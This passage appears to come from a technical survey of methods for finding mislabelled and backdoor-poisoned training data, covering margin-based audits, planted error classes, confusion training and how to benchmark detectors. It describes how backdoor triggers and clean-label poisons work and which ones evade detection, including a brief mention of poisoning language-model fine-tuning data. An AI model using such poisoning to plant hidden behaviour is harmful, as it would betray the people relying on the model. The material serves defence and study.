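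The effect of a backdoor is harder to predict. An attacker might add a small patch to photographs of cats and label them "frog". The photographs still contain cats, and the layers used in the audit might reflect that. But the patched images also share a patch and a label, and enough of them would pull the class mean for "frog" towards themselves. Evidence on backdoors has to come from other gradient-based detectors, such as *GradSentry* (2026), which filters data for fine-tuning language models.

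### Auditing data that stay with their owner

The audit also works when the auditor isn't allowed to see the data, as might happen with medical records. The data's owner runs the model and computes both allocations for every example. For K classes, the owner sends the auditor 2K + 4 numbers per example: the similarity of each allocation to each class before scaling, the squared lengths of the two allocations, and the two labels. The auditor can reproduce every flag exactly from these numbers and the length and size of each class total. For CIFAR-10, the owner sends 24 numbers per image instead of 3,072 pixel values.

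Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the images by training a network on those numbers. Its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average image of each class. When they used each reconstruction to pick out the original from 1,000 images, they succeeded 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. This is reassuring, but it covers only one attack and is not a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The arrangement also protects only the owner, because an owner who wanted to hide bad labels could send made-up numbers and the auditor could not check them against the data.

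## Planting deliberately wrong labels during training

The label-swap audit works on a finished model. A checker who can also train the model can mix in labels known to be wrong and observe how the model responds to them. Two methods use this idea to find ordinary label noise. Confusion training uses it to find backdoors, and interprets the model's response in the opposite way.

### An extra class that contains only errors

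Pleiss and colleagues score each example by its margin, averaged over training. At epoch t, the margin is

M_t = logit of the observed label − largest other logit

and the area under the margin, or AUM, is the average of M_t over the epochs. (This is the logit margin from the comparison of loss and probability with its sign reversed, so low values are now the suspicious ones.)

Until the network memorises a cat labelled "dog", updates from all the other cats usually keep its cat logit higher, so its margin stays negative. Here are some invented margins over four epochs:

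| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Dog of an unusual breed | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | −2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1.0 |

By epoch 4 the mislabelled cat's margin is nearly as high as the unusual dog's, but its lower average still distinguishes it. Averaging also removes a lot of noise. When Pleiss and colleagues ranked the same data using networks of different designs, the AUM rankings had a correlation above 98%, compared with about 75% for rankings by the margin at a single epoch or by the training loss.

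The checker still needs a cut-off, and zero is a poor one. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore plant errors to find the cut-off:

1. With N examples in c classes, choose N/(c + 1) examples at random and move them to a new class, c + 1, that doesn't correspond to anything.
2. Train the network, with one extra output, until the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, and record every example's AUM.
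3. Find the 99th percentile of the planted examples' AUMs.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different planted set, to check the examples that were planted the first time.

The planted class is about as large as an average real class, which for 45,000 images means 4,091 planted examples with ten classes and 446 with a hundred. The planted images have nothing in common except their label, so the network can learn that label only by memorising each image, much as it does with random errors. Giving them random labels from the existing classes would be less reliable, because a random label might correct an example that was already mislabelled.

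Stopping at the learning-rate drop, about halfway through normal training, keeps the network from memorising too much. Two half-length runs take about as much computation as one full run.

If real errors behave like planted ones, setting the cut-off at the 99th percentile gives a recall of about 99%, because that share of the errors will fall below it. The procedure doesn't limit how many correctly labelled examples also fall below the cut-off. This may be why CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, were hardest at low noise levels, where the same number of false flags lowers precision more. At high levels of random noise, precision and recall were consistently 90% or more.

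Pleiss and colleagues also removed the flagged examples and trained a new network on the rest. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, this reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on the correct labels. With 80% noise the gap was much wider: test error was 45.6% after removing the flagged examples and 12.6% when training only on the correct labels.

On the original CIFAR-100, with no added noise, the method removed 13% of the images and test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. Some of those images may have had acceptable labels. With 20% noise added, removing the flagged examples gave a slightly lower error than training on every correctly labelled example (34.5% against 35.5%), so some images with acceptable labels must also have been raising this small network's error. On the full ImageNet, the method removed 2.7% of the images and error hardly changed,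 from 24.2% to 24.4%.

### When real errors are more common than planted ones

The cut-off fails if annotators often make the same mistake. When Pleiss and colleagues tested pairflip noise, recall was high when 20% of the labels were wrong but poor at 30% and 40%.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are ten real classes, and the network has learned how often each label occurs among birds but can't yet tell one bird from another. A label's logit then follows the logarithm of its frequency, which gives these margins:

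| Noise | Bird with a wrong label | Bird moved to the planted class |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, spread over nine classes | ln(0.044/0.6) = −2.60 | ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 |
| 40%, all labelled "dog" | ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 | ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 |
| 20%, all labelled "dog" | ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 | ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 |

When errors are spread out, a mislabelled bird scores lower than a planted one, and the method flags it. When 40% of birds carry the label "dog", a mislabelled bird scores well above the planted ones, and the method misses it. The last row suggests that the method should also miss errors under 20% pairflip noise, but it didn't in the experiments. This is probably because the cut-off is the 99th percentile of the planted scores rather than their average, which is high enough to catch errors in the milder case.

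This failure left test error high on CIFAR-10 with 40% pairflip noise. Removing the flagged examples lowered it only from 43.7% to 41.3%, whereas the best competing method reached 16.0%. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that noise this heavy and systematic is rare in practice. They suggest that planted examples designed for such noise might set a better cut-off, but whoever checks the data would then need some idea of which classes annotators confuse.

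Researchers still use the method. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* applies both the planted class, with its 99th-percentile threshold, and confident learning to measure whether a new loss function makes errors easier to find. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) groups AUM with other detectors that depend heavily on the underlying model, and proposes calibrating that model so that its confidence matches how often it is right. When AUM is computed on logits, the simplest form of calibration, dividing every logit by the same constant, would not affect which examples are flagged because it rescales the real and planted margins equally. Calibration can change the flags only if the correction differs between checkpoints or classes.

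### Training a detector on planted errors

AUM reduces a whole training run to one number. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, keep the whole curve and let a second network work out which shapes are suspicious. They plant the wrong labels in a different dataset from the one under inspection:

1. Take a dataset with mostly correct labels, change some of them, and keep a record of which ones.
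2. Train a classifier on it, and save the probability of each example's observed label at every epoch.
3. Train a small recurrent network (an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time) to predict from each curve whether the label was changed.
4. Train a classifier on the dataset to be checked, save the same curves, and run the detector on them.

The standard detector was trained on CIFAR-100 with 30% symmetric noise. Its only input is the probability of the observed label, so it can be applied unchanged to a dataset with a different number of classes. On average, the probability curves of mislabelled examples are lower and vary more, especially late in training. In the three correct detections that Jia and colleagues examined, the epochs before the learning rate dropped, the ones AUM uses, mattered most, but the detector also used later ones.

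In their tests, the detector ranked planted errors more accurately than AUM under both symmetric and pairflip noise. They also took five public datasets to which they had added no noise, removed the flagged examples, and retrained on the rest. Two of these datasets, WebVision50 and Clothing100K, contain web images with many genuine labelling errors.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all data | After removing AUM flags | Share AUM removed | After removing the detector's flags |
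|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 3.0% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0% | 68.2% | 13.0% | 68.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.7% | 51.4% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| WebVision50 | 78.6% | 80.2% | 17.8% | 81.4% |
| Clothing100K | 64.2% | 66.5% | 16.7% | 68.2% |

The detector beat AUM in each of these comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. However, the AUM accuracies are identical to those Pleiss and colleagues published two years earlier, so they probably come from the original runs. Small differences in how the two groups trained their networks could therefore account for part of a one-point gap. On CIFAR-100 with added noise, the two methods were about level, and AUM was ahead at 40% and 80% noise.

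### What the detector never saw

A detector trained on planted errors learns to recognise the kinds of errors that were planted. With 30% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, only about 0.3% of the images in a class receive each wrong label. The classifier therefore gives that label a probability close to zero until memorisation begins, and the detector learns to associate wrong labels with a near-zero initial probability.

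Suppose annotators labelled 20% of the maples in some dataset "oak", so that the classifier learns to give "oak" a probability of about 0.20 for a typical maple. In the detector's training data, a curve that stayed at 0.20 for many epochs was more likely to belong to a difficult image with a correct label. The detector may well accept the mislabelled maples as correct for that reason, and its good results on planted errors would not reveal the failure. Planted errors were also easier to find than genuine ones in the tumour data and in CIFAR-100N, which is a reason to take the problem seriously.

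Jia and colleagues found some evidence of this weakness, as detection got worse under pairflip noise. They recommend paying more attention to different kinds of noise. They also tried a more realistic kind, in which wrong labels stay within one of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes, so a maple can become an oak but not a bus. The method still beat AUM at every noise level they tested.

One remedy is to plant errors in the dataset under inspection and continue training the detector on them. This clearly improved detection on Caltech-256, which contains general photographs, and CUB-200, which contains photographs of birds labeled by species. It helps adapt the detector to the images and network it will be used with, but the planted errors are still a guess about the mistakes annotators make.

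The dataset used to train the detector may already contain wrong labels, in which case the detector learns from some curves that are marked correct but belong to wrong labels. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10's labels twice, recorded only the second round of changes, and tested the resulting detectors on Caltech-256. They considered the results satisfactory as long as no more than 20% of the labels were wrong before the recorded changes.

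The detector could also come to rely on the training schedule. Jia and colleagues generally used 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and a probability curve often bends when the rate drops. Someone checking data with a different schedule would be wise to train a new detector. The LSTM trains quickly because it is small, but training a classifier to produce the curves is slow.

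### Breaking the link between image and class

AUM and the probability curve are unlikely to expose a backdoor that the network has learned, because the network then fits the poisoned examples well. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, by Qi, Xie and colleagues, presents confusion training, which is designed to exploit this good fit.

The checker needs a small set of images that contain no trigger. It gives these images random wrong labels that change at every training step. A network trained on cats labelled "truck", then "bird", then "ship" can no longer use a cat's appearance to predict a label. But none of these images contains the attacker's patch, so the wrong labels don't contradict the rule that the patch means "frog". If the network still predicts an example's observed label after this training, it is probably relying on something other than the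 ordinary content of the image.

The full procedure repeats the treatment on smaller and smaller sets:

```
current set = the whole dataset
for each of 6 rounds:
    train a model on the current set in the normal way
    for 6,000 steps:
        take a batch from the current set with its observed labels
        take a batch of trigger-free images with new random wrong labels
        update the model, giving 5% of the weight to the first batch
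            and 95% to the second
    after rounds 1 to 5:
        sort the whole dataset by loss
        current set = the 1/2, 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 or 1/100 with the lowest loss
flag examples in suspect classes whose observed label the model still predicts
```

Qi and colleagues compare the shrinking sets to distillation. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, or 0.3%. The last round starts from the 500 images with the lowest loss, and if all 150 poisoned images are among them, they make up 30% of the set. The trigger is then one of the strongest patterns in the data, so the network learns it even better. Each round sorts the whole dataset again, so a poisoned image that drops out early can come back.

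Excluding the class that the first, normally trained model predicts for each image pushes the network's accuracy on clean images below chance (below 10% for ten classes), which reduces false alarms. It also means that nobody has to label the trigger-free images, though someone must still make sure they contain no triggers.

Even so, the model would predict the labels of a few per cent of clean images by chance. The last step therefore looks for suspect classes before flagging any images. Within each class, it separates the images whose label the model still predicts from the rest, and checks whether two clusters describe the model's internal features much better than one. Only images in classes that pass this test can be flagged.

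### Good fit as a warning sign

Confusion training reverses the usual meaning of a well-fitted example. In ordinary training, the examples that the model fits badly are the ones to recheck. After confusion training, the suspects are those it still fits:

| Example | During ordinary training, before memorisation | After confusion training |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | Fits well, no flag | Fits badly, no flag |
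| Cat labelled "dog" by an annotator | Fits badly, flag | Fits badly, no flag |
| Cat with a patch, labelled "frog" by an attacker | Fits well once the model has learned the patch, no flag | Still fits, flag |
| Frog with a trigger, correctly labelled "frog" | Fits well, no flag | Still fits, flag |

A dataset that passes confusion training may still contain many annotation mistakes, and correcting those mistakes may leave every backdoored image in place. Detecting both problems requires running both kinds of test and keeping the results separate, because averaging the two scores would tend to cancel them out.

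The first of these readings is also useful only until the model has fitted its training labels. In the fitted image models that Li and colleagues studied, looking for disagreement between the model's prediction and the observed label found at most 7% of the wrong labels. By then the model fits the attacker's "frog" as well as the annotator's "dog", so a good fit alone no longer tells the two apart.

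The last row of the table covers clean-label poison. Confusion training can catch it because the method doesn't need a labelling error, only a trigger that the network can learn separately from the normal content of the image. (A backdoor planted by changing labels alone is a different matter, since the training images then contain no trigger.)

### The original results

Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and 14 types of attack. They used 2,000 trigger-free examples each for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (traffic signs), and 5,000 each for ImageNet and Ember (features from Windows programs, some of them malware). The table covers the main experiments. The false positive rate is the share of unpoisoned examples that the method flags.

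| Dataset | Attacks | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 96.0–100% | 0.3–3.5% |
| GTSRB | 9 | 94.2–100% | 0–2.6% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 99.5–100% | 0.1% |
| Ember | 2 | 99.8–99.9% | 3.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, each of the seven competing detectors fell below 80% recall on at least one attack. Confusion training found every poisoned example in the two clean-label attacks, with false positive rates of 0.3 to 0.7%.

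Even when the false positive rate is low, most flags can be wrong, because poisoned examples are rare. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the method found all 150 poisoned images but also flagged 1.0% of the other 49,850. That is about 500 good images, so precision was about 23%. Against Adap-Blend, an attack designed to evade detectors, precision was about 8%. Precision was much higher on ImageNet, at about 91%, because the attacker had poisoned 1% of a much larger dataset and the false positive rate was tiny.

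The method also flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 4.0% of Ember when neither contained any poison, so a list of flagged examples is not evidence of an attack. The list is good enough for choosing what to discard from a large dataset, but much less useful for detecting tampering.

Several changes made the results worse:

- With only 250 trigger-free images on CIFAR-10, false positive rates rose to between 2% and 21%. Recall was lowest against Adap-Patch, at 84%.
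- ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed. Qi and colleagues believe that the method needs a network that is easy to train.
- Recall was 86.6% against an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger moves each class to the next one. Here the network has to recognise the original class to predict the attacker's label, so confusion damages the backdoor too.
- Recall was 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern for the network to latch on to.

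Qi and colleagues also prove that the method works with high probability for a linear model separating two simple clouds of points. They say the proof is not a security guarantee for deep networks.

### Less reliable in other hands

Two groups tested confusion training in 2026 while proposing detectors of their own, and both got weaker results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, gave it 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10, and ran every test ten times:

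| Dataset | Attacks | Mean recall | Mean false positive rate | Attacks with zero recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 80% | 2.8% | BPP, Adap-Blend |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 62% | 1.3% | BPP, FTrojan, WaNet |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 87% | 1.2% | BAAT |

Recall was at least 77% in 24 of the 30 combinations of dataset and attack, and exactly zero in the other six. The method could fail completely if it picks the wrong class as suspect, because it then can't flag any poisoned examples, or if the early rounds distil the wrong images.

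The smaller clean set does not easily explain the failures. Qi and colleagues still found 93% of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 with 250 clean images, whereas Yang and colleagues found none with 300. On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used 30 clean images per class, or 6,000 in total, which is more than Qi and colleagues ever used, but recall against BAAT was still zero. The type of attack doesn't predict failure very well either. The method found none of the poison from WaNet, which warps the image slightly, on CIFAR-100, but it found 97% on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on Tiny ImageNet. Differences in how the two groups set up the attacks or the detector may have played a part. Finding no poison in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

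Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested confusion training on datasets with classes of unequal size, which are more typical of real data. They kept one class of CIFAR-10 large, shrank the other nine, and had the attacker relabel images from small classes as the large one. When the large class was twice the size of the others, confusion training had a recall of 69 to 93% against nine of the ten attacks and 11% against the other. False positive rates were mostly above 8%, and one reached 38%. When the large class was 100 times the size of the others, recall was zero against seven of the attacks and at most 22% against the rest.

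Lin and colleagues point out that many detectors rely on statistics for a whole class or dataset. The large class dominates those statistics, and the small classes have too few examples to make them stable. Confusion training relies on such statistics when it searches for suspect classes. Lin and colleagues did not tune specially for unequal classes, so a careful user might get better results, but a detector that misses everything when classes are imbalanced 100 to 1 is a poor choice for data on rare diseases or unusual road signs.

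The newer tests also give mixed results for clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues detected 91 to 100% of the poisoned images from each of the four attacks they tried. BAAT, which uses a change in the image's content as its trigger, was easy to detect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but went undetected on Tiny ImageNet. In the mildly unequal data, Lin and colleagues measured a recall of 90% for SIG, 75% for Sleeper Agent and 11% for Narcissus. The Narcissus trigger imitates features of the target class, which may be why it so often escapes detection. Confusion training teaches the network to ignore those features, and this could make it ignore the trigger too.

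## Testing a detector on simulated corruption

Confusion training did much worse when other groups tested it on their own attacks and datasets, so a published recall depends on the test as well as the detector. Nobody can calculate recall on a real dataset, because that takes a list of every wrong label, including those the detector missed. Experimenters can calculate it on simulated corruption, because they put the errors in and know where they are.

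### Keeping the answers hidden

A basic test has six steps:

1. Take a dataset whose labels seem to be correct.
2. Choose a type of corruption and a rate, such as 10% of the examples.
3. Corrupt that share, and save a record of which examples changed and what they were before.
4. Train a model on the corrupted data and run the detector, without access to the record.
5. Compare the flags with the record.
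6. Repeat with other random seeds, rates and types of corruption.

The model in step 4 should be trained from scratch. If it has already trained on the original labels, its predictions will partly reveal to the detector which labels were changed.

Many of these detectors also change labels, and those changes need to be listed separately from the simulated errors. Suppose an experimenter flips 4,500 labels in a set of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, then tests the method that moves examples to an invented extra class. The method moves 4,091 images and uses the list of them to set its cut-off. Only the experimenter's 4,500 flips count as errors in the scoring, and the method must not have access to the list of those flips. About 409 of the moved images will already have had their labels flipped. The experimenter can score those in the method's second run, which restores their observed labels.

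A detector's results can vary widely between runs, so one run is not enough to test it. Li and colleagues' uneven results on question pairs came from five runs that audited the same examples with different training seeds. The share of examples flagged ranged from 2.3% to 46.7%. A thorough test would also redraw the corruption, especially on a small dataset, where a few unusually easy or hard errors can change the result.

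### Ways to make bad examples

| Generator | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | Gives random examples a random wrong class | Scattered mistakes, usually the easiest to find |
| Flips to a similar class | Moves a share of each class to one related class | Repeated confusion between two classes |
| Flips to the highest-scoring wrong class | Uses a trained model to pick each new label | Mistakes that are plausible for the individual example |
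| BadLabel | Gives examples the class that fits them least | Reliance on wrong labels having a high loss |
| Backdoor insertion | Adds a trigger and, in most attacks, changes the label | Poison that the model can learn as a separate pattern |
| Recorded human errors | Pairs annotators' labels with more reliable ones | Mistakes that people have really made |

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They trained a network on the original labels, then gave 10% of the images the wrong class that this network scored highest. After training on the corrupted labels, they ranked the images by self-influence. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% each for influence functions and a third method.

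The network in that test predicted 99.6% of its training labels. Even if every failure was on a wrong label, it had fitted at least 96% of the wrong labels. This made the final model difficult to audit, although TracIn could also use earlier checkpoints. The best checkpoint for exposing errors varied by class, with mislabelled deer and frogs more prominent at epoch 30 and mislabelled trucks at epoch 150. Recall is therefore worth reporting for each class, since a detector with good average recall can still find very few of the errors in one class.

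*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) produces label noise that is much less like an annotator's mistake. It trains a network on correct labels for 120 epochs to find the class that fits each example least, subtracting points from each class in proportion to the loss it would have as the label. It then takes the examples with the lowest scores and relabels each with its worst-fitting class. These tend to be typical examples far from the class boundaries, and their wrong labels form clusters that a network can learn as a pattern.

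On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed this way, the network fitted the wrong labels first. After five epochs they tended to have lower losses than the correct ones, so someone rechecking the examples with the highest losses would mostly find correct labels. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of noise-robust training rather than detection. DivideMix, which separates examples by their loss, reached 95.1% accuracy with 40% symmetric noise but only 58.4% with 40% BadLabel.

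Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the losses by moving all the labels one step in the direction that increases the loss. This step adds most to the classes the network considers least likely. The wrong labels were more sensitive to it and ended up with higher losses than the correct ones. They used the step only early in training, to choose a mostly correct starting set, because it was hard to control later.

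A detector meant to catch careless annotators' mistakes doesn't need to work on BadLabel, because an attacker would need the correct labels and control over a large share of them to produce this noise. BadLabel is more useful for testing whether a detector depends on the early-loss rule.

For the human errors in CIFAR-10N, experimenters treat the original CIFAR-10 labels as true. Each image has three labels from crowd workers. The least noisy set uses the majority vote and has 9% of its labels wrong, while a set that uses one worker's label per image has 17% wrong. The noisiest set contains real mistakes, but it artificially raises the error rate to 40% by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one.

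### Scoring the flags

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples, the experimenter corrupts 1,000 of them, and the detector flags 1,200:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good examples | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 900/1,200, or 0.75, and recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90. The false positive rate is 300/9,000, or 3.3%. The false negative rate, the share of bad examples the detector misses, is 10%.

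Now suppose only 1% of the examples are bad and the detector makes errors at the same rates. It finds 90 of the 100 bad examples and flags 3.3% of the 9,900 good ones, or about 330. Precision falls to 90/420, or about 0.21, even though the detector is no worse than before. Someone checking the flagged examples has to look at almost five, on average, to find one bad one.

Tests on backdoors give almost exactly these numbers. In *MISF*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that starts from generated images and a small verified set, then repeatedly retrains on the examples it classifies as clean. On satellite photographs with 10% of the images poisoned, it had an average recall of 0.997 and a false positive rate of 3.6%, which implies a precision of about 0.75. With 1% poisoned, recall was 0.998 and the false positive rate was 3.8%, which implies a precision of about 0.21. Every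 poisoned image in these tests had a changed label, so a detector could find it by recognising what was in the picture. Chen and colleagues leave the detection of poisoned images with unchanged labels as an open problem.

AUC doesn't reflect this fall in precision because it measures the chance that a random bad example outranks a random good one, which doesn't depend on how rare bad examples are. AUC is useful for comparing rankings before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable list of flagged examples.

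Pickler and colleagues compare detectors by their false negative rate when each flags exactly as many examples as there are bad ones. For every bad example a detector misses, it then flags one good example, so precision and recall are equal. If 820 of the 1,000 most suspect examples in the first case were bad, precision and recall would both be 82% and the false negative rate would be 18%.

This measure needs to be compared with chance, because a random ranking misses 80% of the errors when 20% of labels are wrong but only 50% when half are wrong. One score in the benchmark missed 7.2% of the errors on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric noise and 5.7% at 50%. Those miss rates are 9% and about 11% of the chance rates, so the score did slightly worse relative to chance at the higher noise level.

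### Estimating how many labels are wrong

It is tempting to use the share of examples flagged as an estimate of the noise rate. Li and colleagues call this share the reading. With N examples, the number of correct flags is N × noise rate × recall. It is also N × reading × precision. Setting the two equal gives

reading = noise rate × recall / precision

In the first example, the flagged share is 0.10 × 0.90/0.75 = 0.12. This is higher than the true noise rate of 0.10 because the detector makes 300 false flags and misses only 100 errors. If it had flagged 600 examples, 570 of them correctly, its precision would be 0.95, its recall 0.57 and the flagged share 0.06. The flagged share underestimates the noise whenever missed errors outnumber false flags.

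The table gives readings for the small vision transformer that Li and colleagues audited:

| Labels | Truly wrong | Audit after 2 epochs | Audit after 40 epochs | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, mildest | 8.3% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random classes | 58.4% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
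| CIFAR-100, original labels | 0% (assumed) | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 19.8% |

After 40 epochs the audit's flags were mostly correct, but it missed some of the noisy labels, so its readings were too low wherever there was noise. They were still far more useful than counting the labels that the fitted model failed to predict, which gave readings of 0 to 1.9% on the noisy CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100N sets. After two epochs the audit's readings were accurate on CIFAR-10 but much too high on Food-101N. The model could predict only about 65% of its Food-101N training labels at that point, and many of the flags were on correct labels it hadn't learned yet.

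A detector can also estimate the noise rate accurately even when many of its flags are wrong. Confident learning flagged 19.8% of Food-101N, close to the true error rate of 19.2%, but only 46% of its flags were correct. The total was close because it falsely flagged about as many labels as it missed.

Li and colleagues describe the share of labels flagged by a fitted model as a lower bound on the noise rate. That held in their 22 main image settings, but it depends on precision being higher than recall. With 1,000 species and 40% of the labels changed at random, precision was 0.92 and recall 0.97, which implies that about 42% of the labels were flagged. The question-pair run also flagged too many labels, 46.7% when the true noise rate was 38.8%. A safer bound is the flagged share multiplied by precision, which can't exceed the noise rate because it counts only correct flags. Someone who doesn't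 know which labels are wrong can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the flagged ones. If 12% of a dataset is flagged and three quarters of the sampled labels are wrong, then at least about 9% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

### Synthetic and real errors in two benchmarks

Pickler and colleagues tested detectors in 17 settings: six with synthetic noise on CIFAR photographs, four with real labelling errors on images, and seven with symmetric noise on tabular data. They broke each method down into the score it computes, how it combines scores across epochs, and whether the model trained on the example being scored. This let them test new combinations as well as published methods.

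The combination they recommend averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs, then takes the logarithm of the highest average for a competing class divided by the average for the observed label. If those averages are 0.60 and 0.30, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. The table shows the share of errors each method missed when it flagged the true number:

| Labels (share wrong) | Recommended score | Final loss | Confident learning, by class | Random flags |
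|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric (20%) | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, pairflip (20%) | 6.1% | 13.3% | 33.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10N, mildest (9%) | 23.4% | 33.9% | 37.4% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest (40%) | 12.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 60% |
| Clothing1M (38%) | 28.4% | 32.3% | 38.4% | 62% |
| Food-101N (19%) | 35.1% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 81% |

Real errors were harder to find than simulated ones. The fairest comparison is between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N, which have the same images and were tested with the same kind of network. Even when half the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, the recommended score missed 5.7% of the errors, less than half the share it missed in either human-labelled set. Clothing1M and Food-101N were tested with different networks and have different images, so the type of error is only one possible reason for their higher miss rates.

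Clothing1M also has a class with 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better than guessing on it. When nearly 90% of the labels in a class are wrong, the correct ones look out of place.

The recommended score is a sensible default, although the benchmark's description of it as "near the top" in every setting is generous. On heart-monitoring data it missed 31% of the errors, while the best method, which clusters loss curves, missed 21%. Its lead over confident learning is more convincing. It missed fewer errors when every method had to flag the same number of examples, which may have put confident learning at a disadvantage, and also when it flagged only as many examples as confident learning flags on its own.

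Scoring examples with models that hadn't trained on them usually made detection worse. On CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise, the share of label errors that the average margin score missed rose from 8% to 19%. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each model had less data to learn from, and that scores from different models may not be comparable. This is compatible with confident learning's strong results in Li and colleagues' tests, where the alternative was a finished model that had memorised the wrong labels. In this benchmark, the simple scores could use the whole training run, which usually stopped before the model had memorised much.

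George and colleagues used more realistic errors in their 2024 benchmark. They took 19 text and tabular datasets that experts had labelled with imperfect automatic rules and that also had true labels. They compared these errors with uniform noise on the same examples, training about three million models in all. Their main measure was how well a new classifier performed when trained on the filtered data, which was only mildly correlated with AUC.

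The methods generally did worse with rule-based errors than with uniform noise. A rule tends to mislabel similar inputs in the same way, so its errors can look like a real pattern in the data. More surprisingly, how well a method did with uniform noise had no clear correlation with how well it did with rule-based errors.

I think the amount of noise may explain part of the difference in difficulty. George and colleagues gave 30% of the examples a label drawn from all the classes, including the true one. Fifteen of the datasets have only two classes, so about half of those draws would leave the label correct, and only 15% of the labels in those datasets would end up wrong. The automatic rules got about 25% wrong on average, ranging from 3% to 50%. A cleaner comparison would match the number of errors in each dataset before comparing how the errors are structured.

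No detector was clearly best. The detectors worked better on datasets where the underlying model was a better classifier, and they tended to flag too many examples from small classes. Both are reasons to test detectors on the dataset that needs checking rather than rely on a ranking from other datasets.

### How a good score can mislead

Simulated noise can fit a detector's assumptions better than real noise does. Uniform flips favor any method that relies on wrong labels being rare and scattered, including a detector trained on such flips. Plausible wrong labels chosen by a network have a similar problem, because they reproduce the network's confusions rather than an annotator's. Tests should include at least one type of noise that violates the detector's main assumption, as pairflip noise does for methods that rely on errors being scattered.

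The "clean" data may also contain errors that nobody recorded. Suppose 270 of the 9,000 supposedly clean examples in the first case were mislabelled from the start, and the detector found 90% of them. Then 243 of its 300 "false" flags were correct, and its real precision was 0.95 instead of the measured 0.75. The problem is worse at low corruption rates, where the original errors can outnumber the planted ones. Checking a sample of the apparent false flags by hand shows roughly how many are real errors.

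Tuning a detector on data where the wrong labels are already known makes it look better than it would be in use. Pickler and colleagues gave the clustering method the true noise rate in place of one of its settings, and it still missed 44.5% of the errors in the mildest CIFAR-10N set. It missed 26.2% when they chose its settings using 1% of the training data, for which they knew which labels were wrong. Tuning on a small set can also make a detector worse. On a dataset of mushrooms, 1% was only about 60 examples, and using them to choose the range of epochs raised the share of errors missed by mean loss from 0.2% to 12.3%.

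George and colleagues found that filtering usually helped when they chose the threshold using correctly labelled validation data. When the validation data was as noisy as the training set, filtering gave no improvement, and the chosen threshold was usually zero, which meant that nothing was filtered. Getting the improvement therefore requires some examples that are known to be correctly labelled.

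The poison rate is a particular problem because defenders rarely know what it is. A detector that always flags 10% of the data may do very well in a test with 10% poison. At a real rate of 1%, at least 90% of its flags will be wrong, and at 30% it can find at most a third of the poison. Tests should vary the poison rate without adjusting the detector to match, and should include a dataset with no poison.

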